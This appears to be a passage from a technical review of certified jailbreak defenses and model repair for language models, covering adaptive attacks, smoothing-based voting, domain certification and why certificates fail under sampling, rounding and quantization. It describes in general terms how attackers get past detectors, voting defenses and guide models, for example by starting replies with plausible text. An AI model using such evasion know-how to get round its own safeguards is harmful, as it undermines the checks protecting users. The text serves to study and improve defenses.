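Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defenses with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defense. The attack success rates originally reported for most of these defenses were near zero. Some target jailbreaks, and others target prompt injection, in which somebody plants instructions in a document or web page that a model reads for its user. The researchers used several kinds of automated search and a public competition with more than 500 participants.

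| Kind of defense | Defenses tested | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% on all three |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 100%, every case tested, 96% |
| Separate detectors | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Above 90% on the first three, 71% on PIGuard |
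| Hidden checks | Data Sentinel, MELON | Every case tested, 95% |

The figures for these attacks measure different things on different defenses, so they can't be used to rank the attacks. On a selected group of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69 percent, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

Of these defenses, training on known attacks most resembles repairing a list of known jailbreaks. MetaSecAlign, a defense of this kind, had a reported attack success rate of only 2 percent on a fixed set of attacks. Nasr and colleagues argue that adversarial training gives real robustness only when developers generate new attacks during training, and then only against the kinds of attack they used. A point repair instead works from a list fixed in advance. ProRepair comes closer to their recommendation because it searches for the worst remaining input, but only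 inside the certified region.

The study shows that attackers can find failures, but not that they can do so with little computing power. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers large amounts of it and didn't try to measure how much was needed. In the detector tests, the attackers also received the detector's confidence score, which a commercial service would normally keep private. Still, the researchers don't consider a defense real protection if a few days of computing on ordinary hardware can break it, and a serious attacker could manage that.

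Later work mostly supports this objection. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) tested two adaptive attacks against two fixed defenses. One attack succeeded 98 percent of the time with no defense, and 97.9 and 93.4 percent of the time against the defenses. The other attack's success rate fell from 50 percent to 39.9 and 35.2 percent. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) adds that a detector that does ten percent better on a fixed test is typically not measurably harder for an adaptive attacker to evade.

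Defenses that inspect hidden states have failed too. According to *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), researchers defeated them by searching for inputs that produce both a harmful reply and ordinary-looking hidden states. Attackers could search the same way for prompts whose hidden states fall outside a certified region.

*Defense-as-Skill* (2026) provides a partial counterexample. Its guard for AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions, kept some of its effect after the attackers adapted. Their success rate fell from 43.3 to 8.3 percent for attacks on private data, but only from 53.3 to 43.3 percent in the hardest category. The attackers had only three rounds to refine their attacks, so attackers with more rounds might do better.

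Automatic judges can also inflate success rates. In *Escaping Alignment* (2026), people checked replies from one model that two automatic judges had counted as jailbreaks. Only 14 percent of the replies counted by one judge were harmful, compared with 79 percent for the other. The results in the table above are less likely to be inflated in this way, because Nasr and colleagues checked the attacks by hand.

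The best figures for the cost of finding a jailbreak come from FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, built a toolkit that combines known jailbreak techniques and ran several hundred thousand prompts against four leading models. FAR.AI counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as biology. Finding one that worked in every area on Grok 4.5 cost $58, and finding one for cyberattacks alone cost $24. Breaking Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one with the toolkit would cost more than $14,000.

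These prices assume little effort from the attacker, and for some models, attackers with expertise found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. An attacker may also need only one answer. The jailbreak of Fable 5 that alarmed US officials was a request about a single codebase, so the price of a universal jailbreak doesn't show what that one cost to find.

The UK AI Security Institute measured how long an expert needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in two leading systems released six months apart. The time rose from ten minutes for the earlier system to more than seven hours for the later one. The third premise is therefore true of weakly defended models and of determined attackers with money and skill, but it may be false of an amateur facing one of the best-defended systems.

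### A precedent in image recognition

Attackers have already got around certificates for image classifiers. One widely used method, randomized smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes the most common label. The more the copies agree, the larger the certified radius, which is measured here between images, not hidden states. In *Breaking certified defenses*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) changed images by much more than this radius in ways that were still hard for a person to notice, such as smooth shifts in brightness. The classifier gave the changed images wrong labels, such as "hook" for a black swan, and issued certificates for those labels.

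On small color photographs, the altered images received larger average radii than the originals at all four noise settings, for example 0.65 compared with 0.47 at one setting. On larger photographs, the average radii were about equal at the lowest noise setting, but at the highest the altered images averaged 0.64 and the originals 1.04.

Each certificate was still correct, since no image within the radius received a different label. The attackers had moved to a region where the classifier consistently gave the wrong label. Ghiasi and colleagues warn that such a certificate doesn't show that the label is right.

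Certificates for repaired models are safer in that an attacker can't obtain one for a new prompt, because the developer decides the correct answer for each listed input before the repair. But a service that computed a radius for each incoming prompt and trusted prompts with a large radius would be vulnerable to the same attack.

Certificates can also help attackers directly. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) used certified radii to guide an attack on image classifiers. The attack found the smallest successful change 74 percent more often than comparable attacks, and its median change was more than 10 percent smaller. Certificates would help much less in attacking a chatbot, because ruling out three trillion prompts barely narrows a search among 10¹⁰².

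### Whether a repair helps outside its region

The fourth premise is false as a general claim, because WARP and FORGE both improved results on inputs they hadn't repaired. But this benefit isn't reliable. The repair in the two-number example had no effect on the second jailbreak, and WARP's sentence-pair classifiers still did worse than guessing on unseen attacks.

None of these tests involved an attacker who adapted to the repair. Hsu and colleagues defined WARP's test sets by how the model behaved before the repair, so nobody searched the repaired model for weaknesses. The success rate of attacks on MetaSecAlign rose from 2 to 96 percent when attackers adapted, which shows how misleading results on fixed attacks can be.

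Persistence alone can cancel a large improvement. Suppose each of an attacker's attempts succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a repair lowers *p*, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, from 10 percent to 1 percent, an attacker who tries ten times succeeds about 10 percent of the time instead of 65 percent. An attacker who tries 500 times still succeeds more than 99 percent of the time. Real attackers also learn from failed attempts, which makes the repair look even less effective.

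Software security offers a discouraging comparison. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026), AI agents took turns attacking and repairing vulnerable programs. The attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender changed the code. In one round, a test confirmed that the patch had stopped the original attack, but the attacker read the patch and broke in again. The rounds weren't independent, because the agents continued from one to the next. Users of a chat service also can't read the model's weights the way the attacker read the patch. Still, a point repair, like that test, gives assurance only about the attacks it covers.

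Evidence against the fourth premise supports using the repair as a patch. No proof covers the improvement, however, so the objection to the guarantee still holds.

### Which replies succeed

One reply is that many failures, including the abusive continuations that FORGE repairs, involve no attacker. The objection's premises can still be true, but its conclusion then applies only to deliberate attacks. The reply also covers harmful requests that a model answers without a jailbreak, as long as the person would give up if refused.

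Another reply is that most people who use jailbreaks copy them. FAR.AI built some of its working attacks from material anyone could find online in about 15 minutes, and the ten-minute jailbreak found by the UK AI Security Institute used a publicly known weakness. Blocking a popular prompt can make failures hard to find for people who can't write their own prompts, but a determined attacker will write another.

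Point repair is poorly suited to this job, however. People usually copy a template and add their own request, and there are about 10¹⁰² possible 20-token requests. A certificate for the template with one request doesn't cover the others. A filter that searches for the template's text can catch it with any request, without changing the weights, although a small edit to the template may get past it. Nasr and colleagues similarly consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers.

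The most important reply is that a defense can be worthwhile even if it isn't certain to work, because it increases the resources an attack requires. If an attack requires more than an attacker has, the third premise is false for that attacker. The UK AI Security Institute also values delay, because strong safeguards on the most capable models can give governments and companies time to prepare before dangerous abilities become cheap and widely available.

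This reply is sound, but the evidence for it so far comes from methods other than provable repair. Companies have made jailbreaks harder with layers of safety training, filters and monitoring, and nobody has measured what a provable repair would add. An attacker who finds one model too hard to jailbreak can also try a weaker one. If anyone can download a model's weights, a repair would do little to stop attackers, because they can keep using the copy they already have.

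## Guarantees that cover more than known prompts

If attackers succeed by using prompts outside the certified region, a developer can try to extend the guarantee to more prompts. One way is to decide how to handle each incoming prompt by a vote over many altered copies of it. Another is to restrict which replies the system can return, whatever the prompt. Both methods add software around the model without repairing its weights, so anyone who obtains the weights can run the model without the protection. In a third approach, the developer changes the weights by repairing the model, searching for a prompt that the repair missed, and repairing the model again.

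### Voting over altered copies

Randomized smoothing, the method behind the image certificates that Ghiasi and colleagues got around, also works on text if random typos replace the random noise. *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) builds a defense on the observation that changing a tenth of an optimized suffix's characters usually stops it from working. A person can still read a request with a few typos. The defense has five steps.

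1. The software makes several copies of the incoming prompt.
2. In each copy it picks a fixed share of the characters at random, such as 10 percent, and replaces each with a random character.
3. The model answers every copy.
4. An automatic judge labels each reply harmful or harmless.
5. If more than half of the replies are harmful, the software returns one of those. Otherwise it returns one of the harmless replies.

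The certificate gives the probability that the vote blocks an attack. It assumes that the attack fails whenever at least *k* characters of its suffix change, and works otherwise. If α is the chance that a single altered copy defeats the attack, and there are *N* copies, the vote blocks the attack with probability

Σ C(*N*, *t*) α^*t* (1 − α)^(*N* − *t*), summed over every *t* from *N*/2 (rounded up) to *N*

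where C(*N*, *t*) is the number of ways to choose *t* copies out of *N*.

Suppose a prompt has 240 characters, the last 100 of which are the suffix, and the software changes 24 characters in each copy. On average, ten of the changes land in the suffix, and the chance that at least six do is 97.8 percent. If *k* is 6, α is therefore about 0.978. With three copies, at least two have to defeat the attack, which happens with probability

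α³ + 3α²(1 − α) ≈ 0.9986

The arithmetic is correct, but it rests on an assumption about the attack, not the model. Nobody can tell a prompt's *k* by reading it, and an attacker can look for a jailbreak that still works when typos are added. A jailbreak written in ordinary English probably will, for the same reason that a harmless request does.

The assumption also fails for the suffixes it was meant to describe. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, measured how often attacks still worked after a given number of character changes. The success rate fell gradually and never reached zero. For optimized suffixes on Llama 2, it roughly followed

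0.292 × e^(−0.376*k*) + 0.013

so about 1.3 percent of attempts would succeed however many characters changed. Part of that remainder may be judging errors, because some judges count a reply that calls the garbled prompt meaningless as a jailbreak.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra therefore make a weaker assumption, that the attack still works with probability at most ε after *k* or more changes. In their main example, *k* is 6 and ε is 0.05. For the prompt above, α is at least 0.95 × 0.978, or 0.929. With α at 0.929, three copies block the attack 98.6 percent of the time, and ten copies block all but about one attempt in 50,000.

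That last figure depends on every suffix being equally fragile. The team estimated ε from the average success rate over many attacks. An average of 5 percent could mean that each suffix works on 5 percent of its altered copies, in which case voting helps enormously. It could also mean that one suffix in 20 works on nearly all of its copies and the others on none. Voting would then let those few suffixes through however many copies it used, and an attacker would keep them and discard the rest. Kumarappan and Mehrotra also assume an attacker who doesn't adapt to the defense during a query, and they tested only models with seven billion weights.

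### What voting can and cannot add

*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, 2026) adds a step that cleans up each altered copy of the prompt before the model reads it. The software changes characters or words at random, then corrects, paraphrases, translates or summarizes the result. The model therefore receives normal text, often without the wording that made the attack work.

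Their theorem drops the assumption about suffixes altogether. If the model refuses each altered copy with probability α, the vote refuses with probability at least 1 − ε whenever

α ≥ 1/2 + √(ln(1/ε) / 2*N*)

A 95 percent guarantee requires α to be at least 0.887 with ten copies, or at least 0.622 with 100. This holds for any kind of jailbreak only because it leaves open the most important question, which is how often the model refuses altered copies of a given attack. A developer can estimate that rate for known attacks but has to guess it for new ones.

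Voting makes the model's more common response to the altered copies more likely to win, so it weakens the defense when α is below one half. Suppose the model refuses 40 percent of the altered copies of some jailbreak, so α is 0.4. A single copy blocks the attack 40 percent of the time, a vote over 11 copies blocks it 25 percent of the time, and a vote over 101 copies blocks it only 2 percent of the time.

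Test results suggest that many jailbreaks are of this unfavorable kind. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded against Vicuna, an open chat model, in Lin and colleagues' tests. AutoDAN-Turbo is an automated attack that combines different jailbreak strategies.

| Attack | No defense | SmoothLLM | Disrupt and rectify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimized suffix | 95.2 | 8.6 | 0 |
| PAIR | 98 | 52 | 20 |
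| AutoDAN-Turbo | 80 | 52 | 38 |
| PAIR, adapted to the defense | – | 60 | 22 |

Both defenses work well against gibberish suffixes and much less well against jailbreaks in fluent language. Robey and colleagues reported a similar pattern in their own tests, where SmoothLLM cut the success rate of optimized suffixes on Vicuna from 98 percent to below 1 percent but only halved that of PAIR. All these percentages are averages over the attacks that the researchers happened to run, and none is certified. No one could have predicted them from either theorem without first measuring how the model responds to altered copies.

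The main drawback of voting is computing time. Lin and colleagues needed 7.7 seconds for ten copies and 0.7 seconds for one. Adding typos to the copies also makes the model less useful. Vicuna's accuracy on a test of following detailed instructions fell from 38.1 to 19.8 percent with SmoothLLM, but only to 36.7 percent with the version that cleans up the copies.

### Certifying every small change to a prompt

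A smoothing certificate can avoid assumptions about the attack if the software hides parts of the prompt instead of garbling them. Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) call their version Certified Semantic Smoothing in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*. The software makes copies of the prompt, each with the developer's instructions intact but only a random selection of the user's tokens visible. The researchers fine-tune the model on prompts with gaps so that it can still tell harmful requests from harmless ones. A vote across the copies then decides whether to refuse.

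An attacker who replaces a few tokens can affect only the copies that reveal at least one of them. Let ρ be the chance that a copy hides all the replaced tokens. Replacing them can change the verdict on at most a share 1 − ρ of the copies, so refusal is certain to keep its majority if the share of copies that refused the original prompt exceeds

1/2 + (1 − ρ)

This is a region guarantee over texts that covers every way of replacing that many tokens, including replacements chosen by someone who can read the model's weights. The software samples copies instead of trying every selection, so the guarantee holds with a stated statistical confidence, here 99.9 percent.

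The defense performed very well in tests. With 70 percent of the user's tokens visible, it cut the success rate of optimized suffixes against a Llama 3 model from 84.2 to 1.2 percent, and two other attacks succeeded at most 1.5 percent of the time. It also lowered accuracy on harmless tasks from 96.5 to 94.1 percent and made replies take about twice as long.

But the certificate at that setting is wrong. If 70 percent of the tokens are visible, a replaced token appears in 70 percent of the copies. If the model had a backdoor that made it comply whenever one particular token was present, inserting that token with a single replacement would make it comply in 70 percent of the copies and change the result of the vote. No proof that treats the model as a black box can rule this out, so the method can't certify robustness to even one changed token.

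The mistake is a mismatch between the theorem, which requires the share of refusals to exceed only 1 − ρ, and its proof, which arrives at the stricter condition given above. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar method that hides words and fills the gaps with synonyms. Its condition has the stricter form, apart from an extra factor for how well the synonyms preserve the meaning. Even the theorem's looser condition can't explain the figures that Cheng and colleagues report. If all 100,000 sampled copies agreed, it would certify at most seven replaced tokens at this setting, but they report an average of 14.6.

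A valid certificate requires hiding more than half of the tokens, which removes much of what the model needs to answer. The table applies the stricter condition to a long prompt, assuming that every copy of the original gets a refusal. The last column gives the accuracy that Cheng and colleagues measured on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam where guessing scores 25 percent.

| Tokens visible | Most replaced tokens a valid proof can cover | MMLU accuracy |
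|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0 | 67.9% |
| 50% | 0 | 65.8% |
| 30% | 1 | 56.1% |
| 10% | 6 | 34.2% |

The measured drop in attack success doesn't depend on the theorem, so the method may still be a good defense. But the theorem's guarantee applies only where the model can barely answer exam questions, so at the setting where the method is useful, it has been tested but not certified.

Even a guarantee covering six changed tokens would give little protection against a human attacker. The proof compares prompts position by position, so it covers replacements but not a suffix added to the end, and a thorough rewording changes more than six tokens. A hidden-token certificate does improve on WARP's ball around a hidden state in one respect, because anyone can check whether a text lies inside the region by counting the tokens that differ.

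### Limiting the replies instead

The objection about regions assumes that a certificate has to list or describe prompts. Emde and colleagues avoid this by putting the limit on replies instead. Their method, VALID, uses two language models. The large one generates a reply to the user's prompt. The small one, called the guide, is trained only on text from the permitted domain. It receives the reply without the prompt and calculates how probable the reply is as text from that domain.

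The software compares the two probabilities. If *y* is a reply of *n* tokens to the prompt *x*, *L*(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the large model gives it and *G*(*y*) is the guide's, then the software releases the reply only if

*L*(*y* | *x*) ≤ 2^(*cn*) × *G*(*y*)

where *c* is a threshold that the developer sets. Otherwise the large model tries again, up to *T* times, after which the system declines to answer.

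The guarantee follows in two steps. A particular reply can get out only if it passes the test, so the chance of the large model writing and releasing it on any one try is at most 2^(*cn*) × *G*(*y*). With up to *T* tries,

P(system returns *y* | *x*) ≤ *T* × 2^(*cn*) × *G*(*y*)

The prompt doesn't appear on the right-hand side of the bound, so the bound holds for every prompt, including jailbreaks that nobody has invented yet.

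The certificate's bound is tighter when the guide gives the text a lower probability. For example, let *c* be 4 and allow one try. Suppose the guide of a medical assistant gives the tokens of a ten-token sentence about tax fraud an average probability of 1 in 100. The bound is (16/100)¹⁰, or about one in 90 million. For a ten-token medical sentence whose tokens get 1 in 10 each, the bound is (16/10)¹⁰, which is greater than 1 and so restricts nothing.

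A jailbreak makes the large model more likely to write the forbidden text, but if that probability rises too far above the guide's, the reply fails the test. Emde and colleagues illustrate this with the sentence "The cow drinks milk". A prompt that tells the model to repeat the sentence can get it blocked, while a vague question about which animal drinks milk may let it through, because the model was unlikely to give exactly that answer. An attacker has to find a prompt that makes the forbidden text likely, but not too likely, without seeing the guide's probabilities, and even the best prompt can't exceed the bound.

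### What the bound leaves out

The bound applies to each text separately, so it is weaker than it first appears. Emde and colleagues consider a service that handles ten requests a second, or about 315 million a year. They suggest that an operator who can tolerate one forbidden reply a year should aim for a bound of about 10⁻⁹. That reasoning works for one particular text, but a plan for tax fraud can be written in countless ways. If a million versions each have a probability just below 10⁻⁹, their combined probability can approach one in 1,000, which would allow about 315,000 forbidden replies a year.

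Bounding the total would require summing the guide's probabilities over all forbidden texts. In the example above, 2^(*cn*) is about 10¹², so to keep the total below 10⁻⁹, the guide would have to give all forbidden ten-token texts a combined probability below about 10⁻²¹. Emde and colleagues consider the sum impractical to compute and instead report the largest bound on their sample of forbidden texts, but an attacker isn't restricted to that sample. The objection about regions therefore still applies in a weaker form. Each bound holds for every prompt, but a differently worded reply may have a looser one.

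The guide also makes errors because it does not see the prompt. "Once a year" is a good answer when someone asks how often to file a tax return and a terrible one when they ask how often to shower, but a tax assistant's guide gives it the same probability in both cases. The guide also measures whether a text resembles its domain, not whether the text is true. *Improving LLM Domain Certification with Pretrained Guide Models* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested this with false medical explanations written in a convincing style. Given one true and one false answer, VALID's guide would rank them correctly about 80 percent of the time, compared with 99 percent when given medical text and unrelated text.

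### How much usefulness the bound costs

Emde and colleagues built a medical assistant from a Llama 3 model with eight billion weights and a guide model with 184 million weights, which they trained on about 200,000 medical questions and answers. They set the threshold so that the system rejected 10 percent of proper medical answers. At that threshold, the bound was below 10⁻¹⁰ for 95 percent of the off-topic texts in their sample.

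Certifying the whole sample requires the bound to hold for the worst text in it, which is harder to achieve. The researchers tested the system on a medical exam and counted an answer as correct only if the large model chose the right option and the software would also have released the full written answer. Zhang and colleagues later repeated the test with the same guide and obtained much lower scores. They also built new guides, called PRISM, by taking a model already trained on general English and training it to separate medical text from other text.

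| System | Certified score at 10⁻⁵ | Certified score at 10⁻¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| VALID, original test | 66.7% | 47.7% |
| VALID, repeated test | 31.8% | 0.4% |
| PRISM, guide trained to predict text | 65.5% | 45.1% |
| PRISM, guide trained to classify text | 72.4% | 72.4% |

Without any certificate, the large model scored 73.4 percent in the original test and 72.5 percent in the repeated one.

The gap between the two VALID results shows how much the certificate depends on the sample of forbidden texts. The certified figure is the worst case over that sample, so adding one text to which the guide assigns a high probability can force a much stricter threshold. Zhang and colleagues drew their off-topic texts from several sources, including real conversations with chatbots, which probably explains most of the difference. A bound of 1 holds for every system, and on one collection of real conversations,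 VALID had to reject more than half of the proper medical answers to achieve any bound below 1.

The bottom row of the table shows almost no tradeoff for the certificate, which uses a classifier's score in place of the guide's probability. The proof of the bound still works because it never uses the fact that *G* is a probability. But the probabilities of all possible texts add up to 1, so a guide that predicts text can't give very many different texts a high probability, whereas a classifier can give a high score to any number of forbidden texts. The certificate is valid for the sample, but beyond the sample its value depends on how well the classifier resists replies written to fool it. Emde and colleagues describe how an attacker can get such a reply by telling the model to begin with a string that the guide rates as plausible and then to answer the forbidden question.

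### Why narrow assistants benefit most

VALID works when a guide model trained only on the permitted domain assigns low probability to forbidden text. That is a reasonable expectation when, for example, a medical assistant is asked about tax fraud. The guide doesn't have to generate good text, because it is only used to detect text outside the domain. It also adds little computation because it is much smaller than the main model.

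A general assistant has to discuss chemistry, finance and computer security, so its guide has to learn all three. The guide then gives similar probabilities to code that fixes a flaw and code that exploits it, so no threshold blocks the exploit without also blocking the fix. A bound on off-topic replies would therefore not have stopped the Fable 5 jailbreak, which looked like an ordinary coding request.

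The same problem occurs inside narrow domains, since the guide of a health assistant has to assign fairly high probability to text about fatal doses. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably can't align a model with human values, only stop it from discussing subjects outside its domain. That may be all an operator needs to keep a banking assistant from producing abuse or a travel assistant from giving recipes for explosives.

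### Repairing again after each failure

Unlike voting or a guide, counterexample-guided repair tries to correct the fault in the model itself, changing the weights repeatedly to widen the certified region. The developer repairs the model on a list of failures, and a search program then looks for another input that violates the condition. If it finds one, the developer adds it to the list and repairs the model again. If the search can prove that no violation remains, the repaired model meets the condition everywhere in the searched set, including on inputs that were never on the list. ProRepair uses a loop of this kind within each of its regions.

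The loop doesn't always end. Suppose a model has a single weight *w*, which starts at 0, and the condition is that *w* must be at least *x* for every *x* from 0 to 1. The search finds a violation at *x* = 0.5, and the smallest repair sets *w* to 0.5. The next violations might be at 0.75, then 0.875, and so on, each halfway between the current *w* and 1. Every repair succeeds on all the inputs found so far, yet the model never meets the condition. If the search always returned the worst violation, it would find *x* = 1 first and one repair would be enough.

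*A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (2023) examines when such a loop must end. It treats repair as robust optimization, which means choosing values that satisfy a constraint in every case in a set. The paper proves that the loop ends for some problems more restricted than neural network repair, and that it can run forever in a more general setting. The case that matters most in practice is repair to meet conditions over bounded sets of inputs, such as requiring an image's label to stay the same under small changes to its pixels, or the safety properties of the aircraft networks. Researchers have often completed such repairs, but the paper does not establish whether the loop must always end.

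For text prompts up to a given length, the loop must end eventually if every repair fixes the whole list, because each round adds a new prompt and there are only finitely many. But there are so many possible prompts that this puts no useful limit on the number of rounds. The loop can also end in failure, when the solver proves that no repair satisfies the whole list. This happened in the two-number example once the list included both the second jailbreak and the harmless prompt.

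The search is a bigger obstacle than the number of rounds. The loop ends with a guarantee only if the search program proves that no failure remains, and the available verifiers handle networks far smaller than a modern language model. A developer can use human testers or automated attacks instead, and each jailbreak they find is a counterexample that improves the next repair. But the loop then stops when the attackers run out of ideas, time or money, and the certificate still covers only the prompts on the list.

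## Whether the certificate holds in the running system

A certificate can fail even for a prompt on the list. FORGE's suppression certificates, for example, guarantee that a harmless token leads the listed toxic ones by 0.1, but only for one fixed hidden state *h*. They apply to the output users see only if the running system meets their assumptions.

| Assumption | What breaks it in use |
|---|---|
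| The text before the repaired position is the same | A new system prompt, earlier turns, tool results, a different token earlier in the reply |
| The software always takes the highest-scoring token | Random sampling |
| The earlier layers are unchanged | Further training, compression, an output table shared with the input |
| The arithmetic is exact | Rounding, which varies with number format, hardware and load |

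### Random sampling

If two tokens compete and the wanted one leads by a gap *g*, software that samples will draw the unwanted one with probability

1 / (1 + e^(*g*/*T*))

where *T* is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the draw is. With a gap of 0.1 and a temperature of 1, that is 47.5 percent. At a temperature of 0.7 it is still 46.4 percent. If seven toxic tokens each score exactly 0.1 below the harmless one, the software picks one of the seven 86 percent of the time.

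Gaps this small are normal because the solver looks for the smallest change, so it usually stops with at least one gap exactly at the minimum. The repair still helps, since a toxic token that led by 2 beforehand had an 88 percent chance against its single competitor. But the certificate only guarantees a ranking, and under sampling, a token with a narrow lead is only slightly more likely to be chosen than its competitor.

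In practice, the effect of sampling varies by model. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compared replies at temperatures of 0 and 0.7. The higher temperature always raised the average harmfulness of the Llama-based models and had no discernible effect on the Mistral-based ones.

### The text before the repaired position

The hidden state *h* depends on every token before it, so it changes with a new system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), an earlier turn in the conversation, or a web page returned by a search tool. If *d* is the harmless token's output row minus a toxic token's, then moving from *h* to a new hidden state *h*′ changes the gap between the two tokens' scores by *d* · (*h*′ − *h*). FORGE's certificate does not limit this change.

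Llama's standard chat template includes the date, which Kaya (2026) fixed in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* so that different runs would be comparable. If a developer certified a prompt under that template without fixing the date, the certificate would cover only the prompt text for that day.

The same thing happens within a reply. If the repaired position is the twentieth token and sampling changes the fifth, the model never reaches the hidden state the proof covers. A developer can certify a request as the opening message of a conversation, but the same request after 30 turns is a different input. Nobody can list all the conversations that might come before it.

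### Rounding

Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so a sum can depend on the order in which its terms are added. In single precision, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0, while 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1. Services usually process several users' requests together, and the size of the batch can change that order. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), OpenAI warns its customers that identical requests may produce slightly different outputs. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that even with greedy decoding, results varied with the batch size and the type and number of processors.

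Changing the number format can also change a model's output. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, ran the same models on the same hardware in two common 16-bit formats, BF16 and FP16. Across six models, 49 to 100 percent of prompts produced different text. In TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion weights, the switch typically shifted each logit by about 0.026, which shifts the gap between two logits by about 0.037. Tokens changed mostly where the top two candidates had nearly equal logits, and the rest of the reply then often differed too.

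FORGE's margin of 0.1 is nearly three times that typical shift, so many, but not all, certified rankings would still hold. BF16 stores numbers between 16 and 32 in steps of 0.125, so logits of 20.05 and 19.95 both become 20, and the certified lead is lost. Such exact ties are common. In one test on TinyLlama, 59 of 100 prompts gave different text in the two formats, and in 30 of those the top two tokens had tied exactly. The other tokens in a reply have no certified margin, and if one of them changes before the repaired position, the certificate no longer applies.

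However, replies with different text often accomplish the same thing. On a set of programming problems, Qwen2.5-3B wrote identical text in both formats only 26.2 percent of the time, but the programs passed or failed the same tests 97.6 percent of the time. Rounding more often produces a reply that the proof doesn't apply to than one that accomplishes something different.

Certificates for whole regions have a related problem. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) showed that two verifiers had approved networks that failed in actual computer arithmetic. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested how much this matters for three image classifiers. With normally trained weights, he found false certificates only at radii of about two millionths or less, and none for test images at the standard radii.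 He then altered the weights to magnify rounding errors. Each network lost less than two percentage points of accuracy, but in the three networks, 24, 204 and 370 certified test images had a nearby image that the network labeled differently.

In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that behave differently when run with a particular numerical precision or order of additions. Every verifier they tested missed this behavior. A regulator who accepts a certificate for somebody else's weights therefore has reason to worry, though a developer who repairs an honestly trained model has little.

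### Low-precision copies

Chat models on phones and laptops are usually 4-bit copies, in which each weight takes one of 16 values within its group. Third parties often make these copies with a single command. Rounding the weights can break a certificate. In the two-number example, the first repair left "refuse" with the row (0.58, 0.36) and "comply" with (0.72, 0.24). Rounding each number to the nearest multiple of 0.25 changes the gap from 0.1 to −0.25, and the model complies again. Rounding to the nearest multiple of 0.2 instead raises the gap to 0.2.

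Quantizing real models can also make them either more or less safe. Kaya tested 4-bit copies of three small chat models, including versions of two that Hsu and colleagues repaired. When he forced each reply to start with the first eight tokens of a compliant one, quantization raised the share of harmful continuations from Qwen2.5-3B from 18.0 to 24.2 percent, according to an automatic judge. Human labels implied a larger rise, of about 19 percentage points. Llama-3.2-3B's compliance with a set of jailbreak prompts fell from 45.0 to 34.8 percent, but it also refused more harmless requests written in the same style.

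The size of the rounding errors doesn't by itself explain the change in refusals. When Kaya added random errors of the same size, their average effect was close to zero, and when he reversed the sign of the real rounding error, the shift in behavior reversed too. Another 4-bit format, Q4_K_M, changed neither model noticeably. So you can't tell from the number of bits whether a copy will still refuse, and each copy has to be tested against its original.

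*Jagged Robustness* (2026) found that 4-bit rounding made a model more deceptive and more willing to fulfil requests from SORRY-Bench, a set of requests that models should refuse. In Kaya's tests, rounding made Llama-3.2-3B less willing to fulfil them. None of these models had a certified repair, but a repair with a lead of 0.1 is unlikely to survive rounding better than refusals learned in ordinary safety training.

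### When one table both reads and writes

Besides the output table *W*, a language model has an input table, which turns each token into a list of numbers for the first layer. Many small models save space by using a single table for both, which is called weight tying. In these models, editing *W* also changes the numbers that the first layer receives. This changes the hidden states, which the proof assumes are fixed.

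As released, all five models that FORGE repaired use the same table for input and output. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) reports this for GPT-2, *Model-Aware Tokenizer Transfer* (2025) for Llama 3.2 with one and three billion weights, and the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) for the two Qwen models. Hsu and colleagues don't say whether they separated the two tables before editing.

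If they didn't, the exact certificates don't follow for the repaired models. This is an inference from how the models are built, and nobody has reported testing it. After the edit the true gap is

*d*′ · *h*′ = *d*′ · *h* + *d*′ · (*h*′ − *h*)

where *d*′ is the difference between the edited rows and *h*′ is the hidden state that the edited model actually produces. The solver guarantees only that *d*′ · *h* is at least 0.1.

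The two-number example shows how the other term can matter. The repair that protects the harmless prompt changes the "comply" row from (0.8, 0.4) to (1, 0.1). Suppose the hidden state is simply the sum of the rows of the tokens in the prompt, and the jailbreak contains the word "comply" once. The hidden state then moves from (1, 2) to (1.2, 1.7), and the gap becomes

−0.7 × 1.2 + 0.4 × 1.7 = −0.16

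so the model complies, even though the solver's own inequality still gives 0.1.

FORGE restricts its edits to a few directions that run through the whole table, so it can't change one token's row in isolation. In a real model with a shared table, an edit could slightly change how the model represents almost every word in a prompt. The effect might still be small, since the edits changed the table by only 2 to 9 percent.

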